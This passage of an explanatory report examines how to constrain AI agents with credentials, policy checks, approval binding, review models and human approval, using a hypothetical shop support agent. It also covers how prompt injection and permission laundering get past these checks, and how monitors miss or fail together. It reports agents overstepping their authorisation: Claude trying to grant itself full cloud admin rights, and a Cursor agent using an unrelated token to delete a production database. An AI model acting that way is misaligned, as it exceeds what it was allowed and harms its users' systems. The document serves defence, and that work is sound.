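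Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, propose a way to enforce order across separate agents and tools. Their design checks four boundaries:

- prompts, which carry instructions to the model;
- tools, which carry out operations;
- data, which comes in from documents, databases and websites;
- context, which holds the state of the conversation from one turn to the next.

Every agent and tool has its own cryptographic key. A call includes its arguments, a policy identifier, and a signature that covers both. The receiving software verifies the signature, confirms that nobody has substituted another policy, and checks the call against the rules for both the caller and the resource. When an operation finishes, the service signs a record of it, called an attestation, which a policy can require before the next step runs. In one example, the report tool needs an attestation that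 the analysis is complete, and the email tool needs one for the report. An injected instruction to send the email before the report is complete fails because the required attestation does not exist and the model cannot forge it.

The design stopped every attack in 174 test cases and blocked no legitimate operation, but those cases repeat only 18 attack variants across different software frameworks. Policy rules, rather than signatures, are the main defence against ten of the eleven attack patterns. A model that has followed an injected instruction still signs its request with a valid key, so someone must have written a rule that forbids the action, because a missing policy adds no restriction.

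Rajagopalan and Rao leave customers to write the policies. They assume that the services storing keys and policies are trustworthy, and that every operation passes through the checking software. An attestation proves that a step finished, but not that the result was good. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose product implements the design.

### Keeping an unplanned sequence within its task

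Prescribed steps don't protect the system when the agent works out the sequence as it goes. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with access to a calendar, email and internal messages. A user asks it only to find free meeting slots. It reads the calendar, searches related emails for background, infers a conflict and messages someone to reschedule. Its standing permissions allow every call, but the user authorised only the calendar lookup. The researchers call this authorisation drift.

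Their checker sits outside the model and starts from a grant supplied by a trusted system, such as permission to read Alice's calendar to find free slots but not to contact anyone. Before each tool call, it works out what the call would do from the tool's registered definition and the actual arguments, ignoring the model's explanation. It then uses a digital fingerprint of the earlier output the call relies on to find the accepted step that produced it, and retrieves the limits in force after that step. The new call's action, resources, purpose, delegation and conditions must all stay within those limits.

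Accepted steps can narrow these limits but never widen them. For resources, the rule is

Res(Bᵢ) = Res(Bᵢ⁻) ∩ Cont(eᵢ).

Here Bᵢ⁻ and Bᵢ are the limits before and after step eᵢ, and Cont(eᵢ) is the set of resources that this step leaves available to later ones. An intersection cannot add resources, so no series of accepted steps can make the emails accessible. The checker blocks the email search, and later steps cannot use a blocked step as justification.

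| Test | With the checker | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1,248 constructed workflows, of which 1,008 called for a block | Missed none | The best simpler check missed 509 |
| 300 workflows planned by a language model | Blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden steps it reached (92.8%) | The best simpler check blocked 163 of 237 (68.8%) |
| 29 planned steps on a real MCP file server | Stopped 9 calls, with no unsafe changes to files | 5 unsafe changes without a checker |

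The perfect score on constructed workflows mainly shows that the software follows its own specification, because the same rules determined the correct answers. The model-planned workflows are better evidence, although Zhang and colleagues counted only decisions whose right answer was clear from the tool call. Most of the 16 misses involved notes or earlier results whose origin was incompletely recorded in the test data. The checks add little delay, with 99% taking less than 0.4 milliseconds.

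The checker covers only calls that pass through it, so it could miss a shell command with hidden effects. It also accepts the initial grant as given. If the shop grants its agent access to every account for every ticket, the checker does not count reading the wrong customer's record as drift. The prototype also blocks any step that draws on the outputs of two different earlier steps, such as a summary of two authorised reports. It would therefore block a reply that combined an order record with a separately retrieved returns policy.

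### Approving the harness as well as the model

An organisation can change almost everything described in this section without changing the model. Liu therefore argues that regulators and buyers should govern the harness separately, with its own approval alongside those for the model and the finished application. Liu defines the harness broadly, to include memory, permission checks and delegation to sub-agents. Approval of a model should not automatically extend to any harness later built around it.

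WildClawBench, a benchmark that Liu cites, ran the same model in four harnesses. GPT-5.4 scored 48.4% in Claude Code and 56.8% in Codex. These scores measure task completion, so they show that the harness affects performance but not which harness is safer.

Liu recommends that organisations record each deployed agent's tools and permission rules, the loop that runs it, how it assembles context, its memory files, how long it keeps sessions, its sandbox and the models it may use. Scrutiny should depend on risk, with less for an agent that only reads internal documents than for one that sends messages or changes records.

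Liu anticipates the objection that "harness" is a new name for a software framework, and replies that most governance rules fail to separate the approvals, whatever the name. A harder problem is that harnesses change constantly, so nobody could approve every edit. An agent that writes to its own memory changes part of its harness while it works. The shop could require new approval only for changes that let new people start the agent, add a new source of text, or remove a person who must act before a draft takes effect, as switching from reviewed replies to automatic ones would.

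## What has to be checked before a sensitive action?

Most of what the shop's agent does needs no approval. If an employee had to approve every account lookup and draft, the few actions that can do lasting harm would be hard to pick out. A company therefore has to decide which actions are sensitive before it decides how to check them.

### Which actions are sensitive

An action is sensitive if it is hard to reverse, costs a lot, has legal effect, moves protected data or affects people outside the organisation. OpenAI uses similar criteria and also asks whether the outcome would be hard to detect. For example, a customer's address sent in the wrong email may go unnoticed until somebody complains.

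Reading data can be sensitive even though it changes nothing. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply is sent limits one way the data could leak, but by then the agent has read the records and may be able to disclose them another way.

| Action by the shop's agent | Why it is or isn't sensitive | Check before it takes effect |
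|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Easy to discard, and no outsider sees it | None |
| Look up the ticket author's account | Brings protected data into the context | The customer has logged in, and the credential opens only that account |
| Send a reply | Impossible to recall, reaches an outsider and may carry personal data | The address belongs to the ticket's author, and a filter finds no other customer's details |
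| Promise compensation in a reply | May commit the shop legally | An employee reads the reply |
| Refund up to 50 dollars | Costs money that is hard to recover | The payment service checks the order, the amount and the day's total |
| Refund more than 50 dollars | Costs more money that is hard to recover | The same checks, and an employee approves that refund |

Promises are the hardest of these to check automatically, because no field in an outgoing email records one. The shop would need an employee to read every reply, or a review model to flag those that might contain a promise.

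An action's sensitivity depends on the details of the request as well as the tool, since the same refund tool can return 5 dollars or 5,000. Automatic labelling of tools also makes mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model label MCP tools by consequence, such as spending money, sending information or deleting something. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, 14% of the tools that belonged to a banned category were not blocked. The shop has few enough tools to label by hand.

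A company can also grade actions by harm instead of sorting them into two groups. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a harm scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

### What the check has to establish

OpenAI's guide lists four questions that an access request should answer: who or what is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what bounds, and how another system can verify the answers. A check on a sensitive action also needs the exact details of the operation. For a 60-dollar refund, it would have to establish:

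- who is acting: the support agent, in the version the shop has approved;
- for whom: the logged-in customer, and the employee responsible for the ticket;
- for what task: settling this complaint about a missing parcel;
- on which resource: the order that the parcel belonged to;
- with what arguments: 60 dollars, paid once;
- to what destination: the card that paid for the order.

Whoever approves the refund has to see these details, taken from the request that will run and from the shop's own records. If the model supplies them, the check may accept something the model made up, as happened when Fable 5.1 quoted consent its user never wrote.

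Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to permission requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request show whether the action can be undone, and distinguish what the agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

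### Binding the approval to the action

Suppose an employee approves the 60-dollar refund at ten o'clock and the agent submits it five minutes later. In between, a colleague may have refunded the same order by hand, or the agent may have rebuilt the request with a different amount. If the payment service checks only that somebody approved a refund on this ticket, it will pay in both cases. Programmers call this gap "time of check to time of use".

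Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify a way to close the gap. Their profile, EBL-Core, appeared in September and sets out requirements that different products could meet. Its authors work for Havenlon, a security company in Chengdu. An action goes through six steps:

1. A trusted system records what the user asked for, including which details the agent may fill in.
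2. The agent proposes one action with every detail filled in, so nothing remains to be chosen later.
3. Software outside the model checks the action against a root policy and an operational policy. Each policy can require evidence, such as an employee's approval. Evidence that is missing, expired, unknown or contradictory does not count. The operational policy can add requirements but cannot weaken the root policy.
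4. If the action passes, the software writes a record of the decision and everything it relied on. This record gives no access by itself.
5. A separate service issues a single-use grant for that action.
6. When the agent uses the grant, the system checks the conditions again and carries out the action.

EBL-Core identifies the approved action by a digital fingerprint,

id(x) = Commit(Canon(x)).

Here x is the complete action, Canon puts it into a standard form, and Commit computes the fingerprint. A different amount or card produces a different fingerprint, so the grant does not work.

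Using the grant changes two things at once:

⟨ISSUED, s⟩ → ⟨CONSUMED, Δ(s, x)⟩.

Before the change, the grant is unused and the protected system is in state s. Afterwards, the grant is used up and the system is in state Δ(s, x), the result of applying action x to s. The final check, the use of the grant and the payment must happen in one indivisible step. If the check and the payment are separate steps, something could still change between them.

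A grant can also expire or be revoked, and neither can be undone. It stops working if the policy, the evidence or the relevant context changes. The refund may still be allowed in that case, but it needs a new decision.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested a small implementation for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous requests to use one grant, and exactly one request succeeded. All 49 fixed test cases gave the specified result. The program kept its grants in its own memory, so the tests show that the rules can run, but not that a real payment system would follow them.

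The indivisible step is harder when another company makes the payment. The shop cannot combine its record of grants with the provider's ledger unless the provider supports that. A provider might at least accept a unique reference for each refund and reject repeats. This would prevent a double payment, but it would not detect that the shop's policy had changed a second earlier.

EBL-Core does not establish that the recorded request matches what the employee wanted, that the evidence is true, or that the agent has no other way to access the money. It also cannot approve a range of actions, such as any refund under $40 this afternoon. Each refund needs its own decision, so a busy shop would have to automate most of these decisions.

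### Who or what decides

A fixed policy, a person or a review model can make the decision. A fixed policy applies the same rules to every request, but it can use only recorded facts, such as an amount or an address. A person can judge whether a complaint is plausible and call the customer, but has limited time and attention. A review model can read every ticket in full, but it can misjudge them.

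Code can require approval before the action, whichever of these decides, but it cannot ensure that the decision is right. For example, the payment service can block any large refund that an employee has not approved, but the employee may still approve one that should have been refused.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems that let users influence an agent's permissions, most of them from research papers. Six accept rules in plain language. Others offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", structured rules, or labels that mark data as private. Five don't ask the user for rules and instead have a model predict them from the request and its context.

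Twelve of the systems enforce their rules deterministically, through ordinary code or, in three cases, by asking the user. Others depend on a model to check whether an action complies or to write the code that checks it.

Michael and Roesner found that designers had three aims: little work for the user, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement. None of the 21 systems achieves all three, and none has enforcement code that anyone has proved correct. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

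They also tried five commercial agents in May and June. These made it easier to change permissions, but they tended to either prompt users often or rely on a review model that users could barely see or control.

- The Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself when the user had selected "Needs approval". In one case it created a draft email.
- Claude Cowork had no setting for withdrawing access to a folder once the user had granted it.
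- ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking.
- Codex had an automatic reviewer that users could switch on and off, but only for all tools at once.

Some of these arrangements have since changed. In October, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

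### How closely people look

Anthropic reported in May that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Its sandbox, a first response to careless approvals, cut the number of prompts by 84%. By August the approval rate was 97%.

If 97% of requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

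The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks commands automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects, and people may read prompts more carefully when their own work is at risk. Still, they would have to read far more carefully before frequent prompts became a dependable defence.

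Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to be more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Deleting data or reading a password file may leave no trace in the code, so a careful code review would not catch it later.

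Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after controlling for how often and how long they had used agents. The data are self-reported and do not show that awareness makes developers careless, but they give little reason to expect a warning to make developers review actions closely.

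Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off the checks. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", a rule that permits almost any action.

### What review models catch and miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic approver that lets the agent read files, and edit those inside the project, without review, since version control can undo the edits. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to a bad decision.

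The classifier has a quick first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first flags. Anthropic tested it on harmless actions and on overeager ones, where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

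The second stage makes the product much less irritating but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is less certain than the 0.4% figure because it comes from only 52 real cases, with about nine misses, rather than 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff. The true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated a vague request as consent to the specific action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

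Auto mode's later miss rates depend heavily on the test. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the August experiment. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting.

An independent stress test of an earlier version of auto mode produced much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of authorised ones. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, with permitted and forbidden targets close together. Some of the actions were of kinds that auto mode never sends to its classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did receive.

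A clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than an ordinary command aimed at the wrong target. To catch a wrong target, the reviewer has to know which targets the user meant. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tests the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting branches. It finds that they perform better when given an explicit statement of what the user has authorised. The shop could give its reviewer the order number and the maximum refund, so that it doesn't have to infer them from the ticket.

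OpenAI's equivalent for Codex reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside the company with a sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, so three cases needed a person.

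In a separate test, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

### When a person in the loop makes an agent safer

The case for human approval depends on people usually refusing unauthorised actions when they can. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

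| How the group decided | Actions beyond the task that it blocked |
|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 59.6% |
| Decided only the cases that a review model passed on | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 39.6% |

The review model left all seven of these actions to a person, so every failure in that group was a person's decision. People who wrote their own rules mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. In this group, 148 actions beyond the task went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of them when asked.

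A user's approval is not enough when the user is acting for somebody else. For example, a shop employee who approves sending out a customer's address has not obtained the customer's agreement. When people are spending their own money, approving a lounge pass can fairly be treated as a decision to buy one, and Yan measured departures from the task rather than harm.

Human approval works best when decisions are few, easy to understand and within the reviewer's expertise. The decline from 17% to 5% over a session shows why the number of decisions matters. As for understanding, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must concern taste rather than safety, but they show that people are reading the plans. Wu, Wermke and colleagues also found that developers who inspect the exact code changes are less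 likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

People who cannot read a shell command cannot judge it, so Cowork relies on a sealed virtual machine instead of their review. But expertise is not sufficient, because the testers who missed most of the dangerous commands were professionals. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

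The system also has to interpret people's answers correctly. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software should not turn it into a standing permission. They would also let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. An employee who refuses a refund, for example, needs a way to specify whether the agent may offer store credit instead.

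At the shop, a limited credential can control four hundred account lookups a day without human approval. An employee who knows the returns policy can reasonably review ten large refunds a day if the order, the amount and the card are on one screen. To check whether the employee is still reading the requests, the shop could occasionally insert a harmless test request that a careful reviewer would refuse.

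## How do the five parts combine into one boundary?

An employee who reviews every large refund protects the shop against large refunds. The agent can still read accounts, send replies and pay small refunds, and the harm it can do that way depends on all five parts together. OpenAI proposes three measures for assessing a deployment as a whole:

- The reachable surface is everything the agent can get to, including the places it can send data.
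- The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place.
- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

OpenAI applies the five parts to its agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The agent's reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and draft a message to an outsider. If a person has to approve each message, the agent can't send one on its own, but it has already read the records by the time a draft is rejected. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both the data such an agent can access and its effects on the outside world.

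The shop's refunds show how the last two measures differ. The agent can pay 50 dollars without approval, but its maximum completed effect is larger, because it can pay one refund after another. If the payment service limits these refunds to a total of 500 dollars a day, that is the most the agent can complete in a day. A 5,000-dollar refund needs an employee's approval, so the agent cannot complete it alone. That refund still counts towards the blast radius, because the employee might approve it by mistake.

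### A formula for illustration

A simple formula can show what each part contributes. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a way of predicting harm. Let C be the set of effects that the agent can bring about:

C = (T ∩ P ∩ W) \ V.

T contains the effects that the tools make possible, P those that the permissions allow, and W those that the workflow can lead to. V contains the effects that a verification step always stops, and the formula removes them. The model does not appear because it determines how likely each effect in C is:

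expected harm = Σ p(e) × h(e), summed over every effect e in C.

Here p(e) is the probability of the effect and h(e) is the harm it does. A more resistant model lowers the probabilities, while removing a tool or a permission eliminates terms from the sum. A check that sometimes fails, such as a classifier or a tired employee, leaves the effect in C but lowers its probability, much like a more resistant model.

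The workflow also affects the probabilities, because it determines who can write to the agent and how often they can try, so the parts are not quite as separate as the formula suggests.

An empty C would be perfectly safe, but the agent could do nothing. Dongol (2026) similarly notes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a monitor denying every call trivially satisfies a formal definition of security. Anyone who shrinks C therefore has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

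### Harmless steps that add up

The formula above treats each effect separately, so it fails for data theft. Looking up customer B and replying to customer A are both ordinary actions, and neither discloses B's address to A unless the agent combines them by putting the address in the reply.

In an example from *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent preparing a summary for executives reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every call, yet the email contains salary data that should have stayed inside the company. The paper calls this "permission laundering".

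C therefore has to cover sequences of actions:

C = {effect(a₁, …, aₙ) : the tools, permissions, workflow and checks let each aᵢ through after a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁}.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a method for part of this calculation. It starts with a set A of capabilities and a list of rules, each stating that certain capabilities together produce another. The closure of A, written cl(A), is the result of applying the rules until they add nothing new. Let u₁ be the ability to read any account, u₂ the ability to message a stranger, and f the forbidden disclosure. With one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f,

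cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

These three capabilities are enough to prove that two sets can each be safe alone but unsafe together. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. Still, the proof shows that the common shortcut of approving each component separately doesn't ensure that the whole is safe.

A company could repeat the calculation after every change, because its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list. Writing a complete list is harder, and in Muruaga's tests a single missing pair let data thefts through again.

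Jiang and colleagues track the data as the agent works instead of listing combinations in advance. Each piece of data carries a set B of the destinations it may still reach. If tool t combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, then

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where Pass(t) is the widest set that the tool's description allows for its output. If the salary data may only appear on the user's screen, so may any summary that includes it, and the software blocks the email. This also depends on accurate descriptions. In one test, descriptions written by experts blocked every attack, while naive ones blocked 27.3%.

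### Why order matters

In Spera's closure, an agent keeps every capability it gains, so the closure cannot represent a system that takes a tool away partway through a task. Dongol studies that case in a system where agents follow a plan that a trusted planner fixes before they read anything untrusted, and a monitor allows or denies each call.

One of these agents looks up a user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. The email is from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the account number. If the monitor withdraws the web tool when the agent reads the email, the fetch fails and the number stays private.

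Three variants give the agent a tool for sending messages and withdraw it at different points:

| When the agent loses the sending tool | What an injected message can still disclose |
|---|---|
| After it has read the email and then a secret | The secret, in the gap before the withdrawal |
| After it has read the email, but before the secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Before it reads the email | Nothing |

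All three agents have the same tool and the same data. Dongol proves that withdrawing every tool an injection could call, by the agent's first untrusted read, prevents leaks even if the model obeys whatever instructions the attacker injects. The machine-checked proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that withdrawn tools are never restored, and that the attacker sees messages but not their exact timing. It doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call, as the shop's does. The shop can still withdraw tools before its agent reads untrusted data, but the proof doesn't guarantee that this will prevent leaks.

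The shop's agent also has to reply after reading a ticket, so withdrawing the reply tool would stop it from finishing its work. The shop could require approval instead, but that can also fail because of the order of events. Suppose a user approves the agent's next message, and an injected instruction takes effect before the agent sends it. The agent then sends the injected message, which uses up the approval and leaks private data, and the monitor blocks the reply the user wanted. Approving the exact text prevents this.

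### The support agent in numbers

Suppose an attacker sends the shop's agent 1,000 tickets, each with an instruction to look up another customer and include that customer's address in the reply. The agent can open every account, and its replies go out automatically. Assume that each ticket has a 0.1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

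1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Now add a check on outgoing replies that misses 17% of the bad ones, independently of whatever fooled the agent. A ticket has to get past both, so its chance of success falls to 0.001 × 0.17 = 0.00017. The chance of at least one disclosure becomes

1 − (1 − 0.00017)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 16%.

If the shop instead removes the agent's ability to send replies, the chance of disclosure through a reply is zero, however many tickets arrive.

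These rates are assumptions chosen for the example. The 0.1% resembles the best single-attempt results for current models, and the 17% matches the miss rate that Anthropic measured for its reviewer on overeager actions. That reviewer missed only 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out, which would reduce the 16% to about 5.5%. Nobody has measured either rate on an agent like the shop's, and the results depend heavily on the first one:

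| Chance of success per ticket | At least one disclosure in 1,000 tickets | With the independent check | With no way to send replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 16% | 0% |
| 1% | More than 99.9% | 82% | 0% |

The zeros apply only to disclosure through replies. If the agent can still open parcel-tracking pages, it can disclose an address by putting it in a web request. The zeros also depend on an employee writing the replies from scratch, because an employee who pastes in the agent's draft unread lets the agent disclose information through replies again.

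The shop could instead give the agent a credential that opens only the account of the logged-in customer who wrote the ticket. The agent could then keep replying, because it would have no other customer's address to disclose. Either change removes one part of the lethal trifecta, but the limited credential is better for this shop because it lets the agent do much more useful work.

Some evidence supports treating the success rate as constant. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. These attackers could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so the shop's attacker would probably do worse.

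For several models, though, successes came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a method that worked and were reusing it. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 63% is the shop attacker's chance of a first disclosure. After that, the attacker could likewise reuse the successful ticket with other customers' names and expect a far higher success rate. But sending one failed ticket 1,000 times would probably give a lower chance than 63%, because the attempts would not be independent.

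### When checks fail together

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the arithmetic behind layered defences: if layers fail independently, an attack's chance of getting through is the product of their miss rates. In the shop's case, the chance of at least one disclosure in n tickets is

1 − (1 − p × m)ⁿ.

Here, p is the probability that an attack in a ticket succeeds against the agent, and m is the probability that the check misses the resulting reply. The 17% miss rate is an average over many kinds of dangerous actions, so m could be much higher. If m is 50%, the chance of a disclosure is 39% instead of 16%. If the check misses every such reply, the chance is 63%, the same as without a check.

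One hostile text can defeat both the agent and the model reviewing it. In the competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that gets past a resistant agent is therefore unusually likely to work on a second model. The competition tested models as agents, not reviewers, so its figures suggest that m will be high but do not measure it.

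Anthropic reduces this risk by keeping tool results away from its reviewer. If a web page contains an instruction to post a file of passwords to an unknown address, the reviewer never receives the page, but it can still detect that the user did not ask for the upload. Anthropic warns that an injection that hijacks the agent may still get past the reviewer. Withholding tool results also means the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found a job's number in a query result or made it up.

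The same separation is harder at the shop, where the hostile text is the customer's request. A reviewer must read the ticket to judge whether a reply answers it. The shop could instead have the reviewer check only whether the reply contains personal data about anyone other than the customer receiving it. The reviewer could do that using only the reply and the customer's record.

Checks can also fail together even when they haven't all read the same hostile text. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of fixed rules and several model reviewers on 560 agent actions that should be blocked.

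| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model reviewers | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one model reviewer | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two reviewers in the table are worth about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one reviewer about 2.1.

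Part of the reason is that some actions are hard for every model to judge. Yang could not establish how much this explains, because the estimate ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method. Using models from different companies helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), mixing model families lowers the correlation but leaves a shared blind spot.

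Yang's results favour pairing a model with ordinary code, but only where the code's rules cover the agent's work. On a separate set of actions in cloud systems and other areas outside the rules, the rules missed 52.9%. Adding cloud rules reduced the rule layer's overall misses by about a fifth but did not improve the combined defence, because the model reviewers already caught the actions that the new rules caught. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and the two layers could then fail together far more often than 1.3% of the time.

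### How a change in one part undoes a limit in another

One of Yang's automated reviewers often referred actions to a person instead of approving or blocking them. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if those referrals count as caught, and 9.8% if they count as missed. The workflow determines which figure applies. If the shop starts processing tickets automatically overnight and nobody is on duty to answer referrals, it has to choose whether those actions wait until morning or go ahead. Letting them go ahead makes the check much weaker, even though its software hasn't changed.

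A new tool and a broader credential can combine in the way Spera describes. Suppose the shop has removed the reply tool and limited the agent to one account per ticket. The delivery team asks for a tool that opens parcel-tracking pages, and a reviewer approves it because the agent can read only the ticket author's data. The sales team asks for access to all accounts so the agent can spot customers with repeated complaints, and another reviewer approves this because the agent has no way to send data out. Each reviewer is right about the system as it stood, but with both changes a hostile ticket can again make the agent send any customer's address to a stranger.

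Adding a capability never makes the closure smaller, so the shop cannot offset a broader credential by adding more tools. It has to withdraw a capability or add a check that always stops the new effect.

An agent may also try to widen its own permissions. In a case that Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. The automatic reviewer blocked the command, but it is an advisory check, and such checks sometimes fail. If an agent can grant such roles, C should include everything those roles allow from the start, even if the agent's own credential looks narrow.

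A better model can make these changes seem acceptable, but a change in the workflow can cancel the improvement. Suppose the shop switches to a model that one hostile ticket in 10,000 can manipulate, instead of one in 1,000. Because the new model is safer, the shop stops requiring customers to log in before they open a ticket, and the number of hostile tickets rises from 1,000 to 10,000. With no other check, the chance of at least one disclosure is 63%, the same as before the upgrade.

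## Which part failed in real incidents?

The shop and its figures are invented, but agents caused real harm in 2026, and six cases are documented well enough to examine part by part. In each, the agent went wrong while working on a task that someone had legitimately given it, and none began with an attacker planting instructions.

### A token in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider, removed the database and the backups stored with it.

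The agent had been working in staging, a test copy of the system. According to an account on bubbles.town, it ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed deleting volumes in production. Railway did not ask for confirmation of the deletion.

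This closely resembles what happened to Hardy's compiler, which also used a permission granted for one purpose to destroy something else. A token limited to either domains or staging would have prevented the deletion. PocketOS eventually recovered its data, after its staff had started rebuilding records from payment receipts and email logs. Particle.news' *PocketOS Data Restored After AI Agent Wipe* reports that Railway has since added a 48-hour delay before deletions become final.

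The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account of what it did. That account is weak evidence of why the agent chose to delete the volume. The token's excessive scope matters more here, and Railway's records could confirm it without relying on the chatbot. Retellings also add errors, such as the Freedom of the Press Foundation's statement that the agent deleted production code, when Crane describes a database.

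### The gym waiting list

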